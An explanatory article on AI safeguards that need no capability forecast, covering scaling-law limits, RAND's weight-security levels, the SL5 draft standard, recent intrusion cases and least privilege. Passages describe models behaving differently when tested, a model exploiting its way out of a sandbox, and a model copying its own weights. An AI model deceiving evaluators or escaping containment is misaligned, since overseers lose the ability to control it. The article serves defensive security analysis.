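# AI safeguards that can be fixed before training without predicting what the model will do

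## The unpredictability argument and the safeguards offered in reply

A capability-independent safeguard is a precaution that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can specify and install before training a model, without forecasting what the model will be able or inclined to do. For example, developers can guard against theft by securing the computers that will hold the model, and they can restrict the networks and tools it will be able to reach. They can also leave hazardous material out of its training text, cap the computing power used to train it, and plan to release it to a few users first.

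These safeguards bear on a dispute about when to review an AI model for danger. According to the unpredictability argument, nobody can analyze a neural network's hazards before training it, so review at that stage is useless and developers have to build the model and test it. Research on forecasting gives considerable support to the premise that hazards can't be analyzed before training. Whether this makes early review useless depends on how much a developer must know about a danger to guard against it.

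### How a model gets its abilities

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have hundreds of billions of these connections. The weights together make up the model and can be stored in a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

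The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers train neural networks on examples rather than writing instructions as they would for ordinary software. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights when it makes mistakes. The first and most expensive stage is pretraining, which Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares to autocomplete. The network processes a text one word at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The algorithm then changes the weights to raise the probability of the actual next word in similar contexts. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Engineers measure the computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

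Pretraining produces a model that continues text, which is seldom what users want. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as good answers to questions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the algorithm strengthens the kinds that earn a reward. They then connect the model to other software and deploy it to their own staff (internal deployment) or to the public. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall these open-weight models afterward.

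Developers choose the data, the size of the network and what to reward, but they do not write the network's skills. A network can learn skills that nobody set as a goal when those skills help with its task. Bowman cites models trained only on written lists of moves from a board game that still came to represent the state of the board internally, which makes the next move easier to predict.

A model's capabilities are what it can do when it or its user tries, and its propensities are what it tends to do when left to choose. A model that can write a computer virus but refuses almost every request for one has the capability but not the propensity. To cause harm, a model usually also needs an affordance, which is something in its surroundings that lets it act, such as a network connection, a password or money. Much of what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change is propensity, and they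 change it imperfectly. Bowman wrote in 2023 that no technique could guarantee appropriate behavior in every situation a model would meet. He added that more capable models are better at recognizing the circumstances of their training, so they may learn to behave as expected there and differently elsewhere.

### What developers can forecast before training

One number is fairly easy to forecast. It is the loss, the average error a model makes in predicting text it has not seen. For each word, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. A model that gave the right word a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that word, and a model that was certain of it scores 0. As developers make networks larger and train them on more text, the average falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale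 Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in slightly simpler notation is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain at any size. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from small models, then put in the N and D of the large one. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. If a developer splits a fixed budget of C FLOP between size and text in the best way, the part of the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C raised to the power −ab/(a + b). If a and b were both 0.3, for example, the power would be −0.15, and ten times the compute would remove about 29 percent of the loss above E.

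OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss this way from small models that, according to Bowman, together used about 0.1 percent of the final model's resources. The method requires care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found the law in models with as few as 4 million weights, but only after trying many training settings at each size. With 4 settings they could see no law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also warn that extrapolation compounds small errors.

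A developer who knows a model's loss still does not know what the model can do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential paper from the AI company Anthropic, centers on this problem. Its best-known example is addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time, but accuracy rose to 8 percent at 13 billion weights and 80 percent at 175 billion. Someone who had studied only the small versions would have had no reason to expect a model that could add. The loss did not predict this jump because it is an average over everything a model predicts. Any one task is a tiny part of that average, so performance on it can change abruptly while the loss changes smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where daily conditions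 are harder to predict than seasonal averages.

The abilities of existing models can also be hard to know. A language model accepts any text as input, so a skill may stay unknown until somebody happens to type something that brings it out. Bowman gives the example of GPT-3, which can solve harder problems when a user asks it to write out its reasoning step by step. People discovered this only several months after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly to the public. Bowman describes a laboratory that trains a larger model than any before as "buying a mystery box", because it can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can say little about which ones. In a competition in summer 2021, professional forecasters predicted the best scores that language models would reach on two tasks in each of the next four years. A year later, the actual results had substantially exceeded the consensus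 for 2024.

Those accounts are several years old, and researchers have since worked on forecasting particular skills. Part of the abruptness came from the scoring method. If an answer with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure, a model can improve for a long time before its score moves. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, accept that a different metric can sometimes smooth out a jump, but they cite other cases where the jump remains. Their main result is that only 18 of 46 tasks (39 percent) from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the other 28, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, jumped late, or showed too much noise or too little trend to use. Results also depended on details of the setup, and one test of commonsense questions gave a clean trend in one group's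 experiments and a curve that changed direction in another's. Lourie, Hu and Cho allow that better technique may fix some of these problems.

Some predictions of what a model will do have already improved, under certain conditions. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often a 12-billion-weight model would solve grade-school math problems, using only models from the same family trained with less compute. The forecast was reliable only when those models included one trained with roughly a hundredth of the target's compute. A developer can usually meet that condition for the next model in a series, but the forecast then comes after a good deal of training has already happened.

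Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked the looser question of how high the best models built with a given amount of pretraining compute score after all the later tuning that people apply to them. Using thousands of models, they estimated a boundary for each of six benchmarks (standard tests) that 98 percent of models should score at or below. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, the boundary was 54 percent on a set of hard competition math problems. They then checked boundaries fitted to older models against newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98. On the math problems, newer models repeatedly scored above it. This is the closest a regulator could come to a forecast from a compute budget alone, but it was tested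 only on models from the next period, a few months later, and only at amounts of compute that both periods covered. Zhang and colleagues also note that a new training recipe could raise the boundary.

The most accurate forecasting methods require a model that is at least partly trained. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to forecast other models' scores on 66 tasks, using the scores from the first 20 percent of the training run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual curve-fitting. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, have a model read solutions written by experts and measure how well it predicts each step. They reason that a model may recognize the right step before it can find it alone. Across 18 models and six hard benchmarks, the ranking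 from this measure had a correlation of 0.81 with the models' true order, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss. The measure also roughly halved the error in projecting scores from early in training to a point with 18 times the compute.

Before any of these methods can start, someone has to name the task and supply a test for it or a set of expert solutions. Forecasts are useful and getting better, but only for dangers that people have already thought of and can measure. These studies also forecast only capabilities, and none tries to predict whether a model will deceive its users or ignore an instruction to stop.

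### A skill that Anthropic had not aimed at

A 2026 case shows how large the surprises can still be. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is strikingly good at breaking into software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), Anthropic's own technical account, states that the company did not explicitly train the model to do this. The skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." This explanation seems plausible, since repairing a flaw in a program requires much of the same understanding as exploiting it.

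The change from the previous model was abrupt. Anthropic's testers had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control of a program, for a set of flaws in the Firefox web browser. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. In another test, the team runs its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grades the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got no further than the third step, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten separate targets. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

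Outside evaluators have confirmed the size of the jump in Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* draws on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and calls the model a major advance in developing exploits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own tests that the model was a step up over earlier leading models. Neither organization can confirm where the skill came from, because only Anthropic knows what went into the training.

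AISI had tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 and describes a field that was already improving rapidly, and Anthropic routinely ran its own tests on each new model. Both knew what kind of danger to expect and that it was growing, but they did not know how large the next step would be. The size of that step decided how Anthropic handled the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, give the exploit skill as a primary reason for a restricted release. This account also covers only capability. Carlini and colleagues say that the model can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser "when directed by a user to do so", which leaves open what it would do unprompted.

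### The argument in steps

With this evidence in hand, the unpredictability argument can run as follows.

1. Training produces a network's behavior. Nobody designs it.
2. No method available before training identifies the specific hazards of the network that training will produce.
3. A precaution requires an identified hazard, because nobody can guard against a danger without knowing what it is.
4. Precaution must therefore wait until the model exists and people can test it.

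Premise 1 is close to a plain description of deep learning. Premise 2 is too strong, since developers can forecast some skills they have named in advance, at least a short way ahead. But Mythos Preview and the 28 irregular tasks show that such forecasts fall far short of a list of hazards. Someone who favors precaution before training can also accept premise 2 without weakening their case.

The capability-independent safeguards give a reason to doubt premise 3. A household fuse cuts the current when too much flows. The electrician who fits it doesn't need to know whether the toaster or the washing machine will one day fail, because she knows that a certain class of dangerous faults must draw a large current through that wire. Similarly, a thief who wants to misuse a model must first obtain its weights, whatever the model is good at, and a model that would damage outside computers needs some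 connection to them. A developer can guard each of these routes without a list of the many different harms that would have to take it.

The difference is easy to miss because writers on the subject often mention the two kinds of ignorance together. Bowman, in the passage on the mystery box, says that laboratories can make few confident predictions about what new capabilities will be "or what preparations they'll need to make" to deploy them responsibly. For some preparations that is right. A filter that blocks a certain kind of dangerous answer has to wait until someone knows that the model can give such answers. Locking up the weights does not have to wait. (Bowman himself draws no conclusion in favor of waiting, and Ganguli and colleagues follow their account of unpredictability with a list of policies to adopt.)

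Premise 3 also weakens the argument's own remedy, testing. If developers can take precautions only against identified hazards, testing has to identify those hazards, and it finds only some of them. Users discovered GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning months after its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed. A developer who refused to act against unidentified hazards would still be exposed to them after testing.

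A defender of the argument can fairly reply that guarding a route has drawbacks, and that nobody can judge whether they are worth accepting without knowing the hazard. The fuse is little trouble, but cutting a model off from the internet or training a smaller one may be a serious drawback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same tension for governments as an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. However, this reply gives up premise 3, because it concedes that people can take precautions against hazards they have not identified. The disagreement is then about which precautions to take and how strict they should be.

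### Bostrom's capability control

The idea of limiting a system instead of predicting it predates today's language models. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how people could control an AI far more intelligent than themselves, and divided the answers into two families. The EA Forum's entry on the subject describes these as capability control, which restricts what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which restricts what it wants to do. Bostrom thought that observing the AI's behavior would not be enough. According to an account of the book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a developer would have to put either kind of control in place before the AI reached superintelligence, because afterward it might be impossible to constrain it at all.

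*Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes, summarizes the four methods of capability control that Bostrom listed. Two of them are boxing, which minimizes the AI's contact with the outside world, and stunting, which limits its abilities, for instance by withholding information. A participant in the reading group suggests that processing speed and memory could also be withheld. Cutting a model off from networks is a form of boxing. Filtering its training data and capping its compute closely resemble stunting and are applied before the system exists.

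The other two methods, incentives and tripwires, work differently. With incentives, the developer arranges the AI's surroundings so that cooperating serves its interests, which requires some idea of its goals. Tripwires are tests, run without the AI's knowledge, that lead to a shutdown if its behavior, abilities or contents cross some boundary. They are the forerunner of the capability-triggered safeguards in the safety frameworks that many AI companies have published. These safeguards start only when tests show that a model has reached a stated capability, so their designers must decide beforehand which capabilities to test for, and the safeguards give no protection until a test has detected one.

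Bostrom did not regard capability control as a full solution, and his doubts also apply to these safeguards. An AI has to interact with the world to be useful, and small channels are hard to close. A strong AI may infer a great deal from little information, and stunting it enough to make it safe may leave it too weak to be useful. According to the reading-group notes, a contained system also only buys time if a less careful developer elsewhere builds an unconstrained one. However, Bostrom was writing about a single machine smarter than the people controlling it, while much of the present concern is about thieves stealing models or customers misusing them. A safeguard that stops a human thief may not stop a superintelligence, so its value depends partly on which of them it has to stop.

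### Four questions for each safeguard

The five safeguards differ in how much foresight they avoid. Four questions bring out the differences.

The first question is whether a developer can install the safeguard before training. The conclusion of the unpredictability argument is that precaution must wait, and a safeguard counts against that conclusion only if it is in place, or at least binding, before the model exists.

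The next question is whether a safeguard's specification names a behavior, a capability or a hazard. A rule that a training cluster must have no outside connections names none of these. A rule that the training data must contain nothing about making nerve agents names a hazard, so whoever wrote it had already identified one. Such a rule can still be worth having, but it covers only dangers that people have thought of, so premise 2 still has some force against it.

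The third question is whether the safeguard weakens as the model gets more capable. Guards on a building stop a human intruder equally well whether the model inside is weak or strong, although a stronger model is a more tempting target. Software barriers can weaken, because a more capable model may find a way through them. Engineers often run programs they distrust in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that escaped two layers of sandbox. It also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, software that cloud companies rely on to keep customers' programs separate, but could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. A developer who relies on software barriers is therefore predicting that the model will not be capable enough to get through them.

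Finally, setting a safeguard's strictness takes some knowledge of the system. An electrician can fit a fuse without knowing which appliance will fail, but has to choose its rating based on what the wire can carry. For AI, the corresponding knowledge is often limited. Anyone can write down a training limit of 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP without foresight, but choosing between them requires some idea of what models of each size can do. The boundaries that Zhang and colleagues drew provide part of that information for six benchmarks, none of which measures a danger directly.

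## Securing the model's weights against theft

Developers who run a model on their own computers can choose who may use it, log requests, refuse some of them, and withdraw the model altogether. A thief who copies the weights escapes these limits by running the copy on their own chips. Developers also fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, and a thief can remove those refusals with further fine-tuning. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centers, Thiergart (2025) considered this much worse than losing expensive intellectual property.

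Stealing a model also spares the thief the cost of training it. The American research organization RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs far less, which RAND puts at under half a cent for about 750 words. Besides chips, a thief needs to know the model's architecture (how the parts of the network fit together), but may be able to work that out from the weights.

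All of this holds whatever the model is good at, and a developer cannot take a leaked file back. By 2024 RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked for good, and it cited news reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. (If a developer publishes the weights on purpose, guarding its own copies no longer achieves anything.)

Weights are also easier to guard than a model's other ingredients. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources. But the weights of a leading model take up terabytes (trillions of bytes), and most people who work with the model never need to read the whole file.

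### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, introduced the scale of security levels that later work on the subject uses. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and senior employees of AI companies, and searched for evidence of real attacks. They identified 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories.

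Four of the categories cover ordinary hacking. An attacker can run unauthorized code on the company's machines, steal or guess passwords, break the system that controls access, or bypass it, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. A fifth category is specific to AI and includes prompts that cause the model's software to execute an attacker's code. The other four are eavesdropping and other unusual access to networks, physical intrusion (up to an armed break-in or a military takeover), compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired at the company.

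Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a computer. Others exploit small lapses far from the target. The breach of the password company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had patched the flaw more than two years earlier.

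RAND also divided attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. The experts scored how likely each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. RAND then assigned each defense to the lowest security level whose attackers could carry out the attack the defense stops. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. A company therefore has to defend against these eight if it worries about states, but not if it worries only about criminals.

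| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, guarded data centers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
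| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, exceptionally reliable suppliers, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The most capable states can mount standard operations more than a hundred times a year but give top priority to only a handful. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a well-guarded data center does little good if a second copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded machine.

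The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore informed judgments about what would work, and following them doesn't guarantee that the weights will be secure. RAND presents the lists as benchmarks to adapt rather than a standard to comply with. In 2024, it judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

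### The 2026 standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that Thiergart co-leads, is trying to make the top level attainable. According to the Institute for Security and Technology in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants American AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. In March 2026 it published a first draft of its requirements, written with government specialists, data center operators and security engineers from leading AI companies. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

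The draft adds to a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which high-security organizations already use. It covers only the requirements that take years to prepare, mainly those concerning buildings, chips and staff, so that companies can have SL5 available by 2028 or 2029.

The buildings follow rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive secrets. Any machine with network access to the protected information must be in a "Red Zone", which is enclosed by a continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling. The zone has no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding stops radio signals from escaping, and wireless devices are forbidden. Only authorized people can enter, through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two of these people must be present at all times. Adding all this to a finished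 data center would be very hard, and Thiergart and colleagues want the shielding designed into the building wherever feasible.

Chips require planning even further ahead, because security features built into them take years to develop. A company that wants such features has to approach the manufacturer before the chip's design is finished. Staffing is also slow, because employees have to be vetted. The draft sorts employees into five tiers and requires interviews with the employees and their references for the top two. But private companies lack a government's investigative powers, and the drafters leave open whether company vetting can be good enough against a hostile state. Thiergart argued in 2025 that the government's own clearance process is too slow for AI companies, which also employ many engineers who are not American citizens.

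These lead times are a problem for the unpredictability argument, which calls for testing before precautions. Suppose a developer has prepared nothing and learns from tests in 2028 that hostile states would want to steal its new model. It would then need years of construction and hiring to secure the weights, which would already be on its machines. Only a company that started preparing long before it had the model could complete the activation in six months.

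### How the main measures work

The simplest measure is to keep the weights on few machines. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other forms of control, because a company cannot monitor copies it has lost track of. Thiergart and colleagues take it much further. Their whole SL5 network is air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. Inside it, further isolated "Weight Enclaves" hold the machines that need direct access to the weights to train, run or examine a model. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively, but researchers and models can try out new programs elsewhere on the network.

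Staff outside the enclave still need to use the model, so RAND proposes an interface that lets them query it but gives them no easy way to copy the weights. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with direct access to them falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

Encryption protects a model's weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. To run the model, though, a chip has to decrypt the weights, and an intruder who controls the host computer may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip first uses a secret key built into its hardware to prove its identity and show that it is running approved software. The owner then sends it the encrypted weights. The chip decrypts them within a protected area that the host cannot read, does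 its calculations there, and encrypts whatever leaves.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored this technology, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. In 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in the chips on sale. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial products are not designed to withstand an attacker with physical access. The drafters also warn that an attacker could leak data by combining several permitted operations, and current products have no mechanism to prevent this.

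Two-person authorization guards against theft by an employee with legitimate access. Nobody can perform a sensitive operation, such as moving the weights, until two authorized people approve it. A company can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither part works alone. A spy then has to recruit two people instead of one. The guidance in the NIST catalog also suggests rotating the approvers, which makes it harder for two of them to arrange a theft.

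The fourth measure, a cap on outgoing data, takes advantage of the size of the file. If S is the size of the weights, k is the factor by which a thief can compress them, and R is the amount of data that can leave each day, the theft takes

t = S / (k × R)

days. Consider a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes in all, behind a cap of 10 gigabytes a day. Without compression the weights take 200 days to leave. A thief who rounds each weight from 16 bits to 4, which costs some quality, has a file one quarter the size and needs 50 days. If hardware enforces the cap, an intruder who has taken over every computer inside still has to wait.

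Fifty days may be too few, because most of the skilled groups that settle into a network stay there for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day would give defenders time to notice a patient intruder, but it would not stop one who went unnoticed. The cap works better with monitoring, because a thief who uses only a tenth of the daily allowance to blend in with normal traffic needs 500 days, even with compression. With a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who used the full allowance would also need 500 days.

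Thieves can also work faster if the weights can leave from several places. If five sites each hold the weights behind their own cap of 10 gigabytes, a thief with access to all five can take a different fifth from each and finish in 10 days instead of 50. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so it has to be combined with searches and guards.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because they imagined different uses for the model. At about six bytes per word, 10 gigabytes holds about 3 million answers of 500 words each. A research team would never notice that limit, but a popular public chatbot would reach it every day. Caps also make it harder to train one model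 at several distant sites, because the sites must exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies carry any data above an enclave's limit on encrypted disks, but they concede that this may make training across sites infeasible.

### How secure developers are now

Developers do not publish a security level, so outsiders depend on estimates by people who deal with them. On May 30, 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, while a few might be starting on SL4 and some were much lower. She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, which SL2 rules out. Her estimate was informal, and she may be inclined to stress the gaps because she heads a project to raise security, but she also had unusually close contact with the companies. The estimate is now a year and a half old, and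 some developers have probably moved up since. Her group's target of 2028 or 2029 suggests that none had reached SL5 by March 2026. Government guidance is also at an early stage. In July, NIST released the first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines the threats to these facilities and the gaps in their security.

Two events in October 2026 gave a partial view of the defenses at leading companies. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a test by Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier by four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency. Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through sales, personnel and IT software from other companies. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal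 messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems but said that they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral said that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. RAND's levels call for a barrier between the office software and the weights, and on either account the agents did not breach it. But because Cathedral held back, its test cannot show how much further a real thief would have got.

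The other case involved an insider. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI discovered an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television on September 30. Investigators allege that one of the company's engineers planted it to capture sensitive conversations about its technology. Security cameras had recorded him near the room about six times, although he was not authorized to enter it. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. It did not say what the recorder had picked up, and the criminal complaint does not give a motive.

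### Ways around the locks

In both cases the likely losses were conversations and documents, which can be valuable without the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's 2024 report, studies the theft of the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. A rival that stole several years' worth of them could save a great deal of time and money, though it would still need chips and data to train its own model.

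The cap on outgoing data can't keep training methods secret. A page of text explaining a new method takes up about 3 kilobytes, which could be sent out in a few hundredths of a second at a rate of 10 gigabytes a day. An employee could also memorize the method or reveal it in a conference talk. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files of AI trade secrets while secretly working for companies in China.

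Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for these insights and define five security levels to match those for weights. Their central measure is compartmentalization, which means giving each person and system only the knowledge their work requires. The first two levels are mostly good practice. At the top two, companies might have to restrict researchers' travel and communication. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. If she is right, leading developers may protect their weights well but still have much of their knowledge stolen.

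A rival can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, through a method called distillation. The rival sends the model a large number of questions and trains another model to produce similar answers. The imitation may be weaker than the original. Ten million answers of 500 words come to about 30 gigabytes, which is three days' allowance under the cap in the example, and the developer meant to sell those answers anyway. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors. One defense at SL3 is to limit how many queries a customer can make with the same credentials, though a rival can open many accounts. Most of RAND's experts were very unsure how feasible AI-specific attacks were. Thiergart and colleagues treat a protected model's outputs as assets to guard along with its weights. Guarding outputs is much easier when only the company's own staff use the model.

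Attackers are also getting better tools. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national program, Nevo expects AI to strengthen adversaries with few resources. There are already signs of this. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system, and Cathedral, a company only months old, needed less than 12 hours to get inside Anthropic's business software. RAND defines each security level by the attackers it stops, and the list of measures is an estimate of what stopping them takes. If AI gives a criminal group some of the skills of a state agency, the measures listed for SL3 may no longer provide SL3 protection. Defenders can use AI too, and OpenAI said its models helped it trace the recorder to the engineer. Guards, an air gap and a hardware cap should also hold up better than software against an attacker who is good at finding flaws in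 programs.

A model might also try to steal its own weights. Thiergart argued that companies should treat their AI systems as a new type of insider threat, since a model with goals of its own might try to copy itself elsewhere. She and her colleagues include this danger in the 2026 draft and expect most defenses against states to help with it, but they have not yet written any measures specific to it. The cap on outgoing data helps because 2 terabytes take just as long to send whether the sender is a person or a model. Other measures are less secure, because a model could weaken them while doing the critical security engineering that the drafters expect models to do. Thiergart recommends containment as a way to gain time, since she does not believe it could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely. Guarding the weights also does not limit what a model can do through its own connections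 while it runs.

Weight security does not prevent harm by people the developer has allowed to use the model. A customer can persuade a model to help with a crime, or an employee can misuse a model she is allowed to use, without accessing the weights. RAND deliberately left misuse of legitimate access out of its report.

### How much foresight it takes

Developers can secure a model's weights before training begins. They have good reason to, because they save copies of the weights throughout the training run, and a thief can take one before anyone has tested the finished model. RAND therefore counts the training system among the places that need protection.

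Specifying each measure also requires no list of dangerous skills, because a wall, a split key and a cap on data work the same way for every model. However, Thiergart and colleagues apply their draft to models that pass capability thresholds set by the developer. A developer can therefore prepare without knowing a model's capabilities, but the decision to activate SL5 depends on them. A developer that relies on tests to make this decision could find out too late that a model needed the stronger protection. RAND mentions the alternative of protecting potentially risky models by default until somebody has assessed them. This removes the need for a test result but slows work on some models that turn out to be harmless.

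The weights of more capable models are harder to secure because these models are more valuable to steal, can help the thief, and may be better at escaping on their own. Greater capability weakens physical measures the least and barriers that rely on flawless software the most.

Developers need only a rough forecast of the model's abilities to decide how strict the security should be. They choose the number of weights before training, so they can calculate the size of the file and set a cap to suit it. They also have to judge who will want to steal the model, because protecting it against criminals is far cheaper than protecting it against a determined state. That judgment depends on roughly how powerful the model will be, but not on whether it will be strongest in biology or hacking, since a state may want a leading model for either.

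## Limiting what the model can reach

Even if nobody can steal a model's weights, the model may still do damage while it runs, through whatever its developer or user has connected it to. These connections are called its affordances. People choose them separately from training and can change them in minutes without altering the weights.

A small firm might use a model to sort the invoices it gets by email. If an employee pastes in each invoice and reads the reply, the worst the model can do is mislead her. With a network connection, the same model could send the firm's customer list to a stranger. With the mailbox password, it could write to customers in the firm's name, and with access to the bank account, it could pay a forged invoice. The model's capabilities and propensities are the same in each case, but the firm could lose more as the model's access grows, up to all the money in the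 account.

A developer's rating of how dangerous a model is can assume that the model has certain tools and access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains why the company rated Astra, a model it was developing in 2026, as its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The rating means that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Although OpenAI cannot easily remove this skill, it can decide what Astra has access to.

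### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a security rule called least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. If a firm uses a model to record invoices, the model has to read new invoices and add lines to a list. It doesn't need to send mail, open other folders or move money. If the firm later wants help with payments, the model can draft them for an employee to approve.

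The firm can write this list of permissions from the job description before it has chosen a model, because nothing on the list depends on how capable the model is or how it tends to behave.

A limit on what the model can reach is reliable only if software outside the model enforces it. An instruction such as "do not send email" may make the model less likely to send email, but the model is still able to, and it may misread the instruction or give more weight to something it reads later. When outside software enforces the limit, the model can only request an action by producing text in an agreed format, and a separate program decides whether to carry it out. If that program has no function for sending email, it cannot send any, whatever the model writes.

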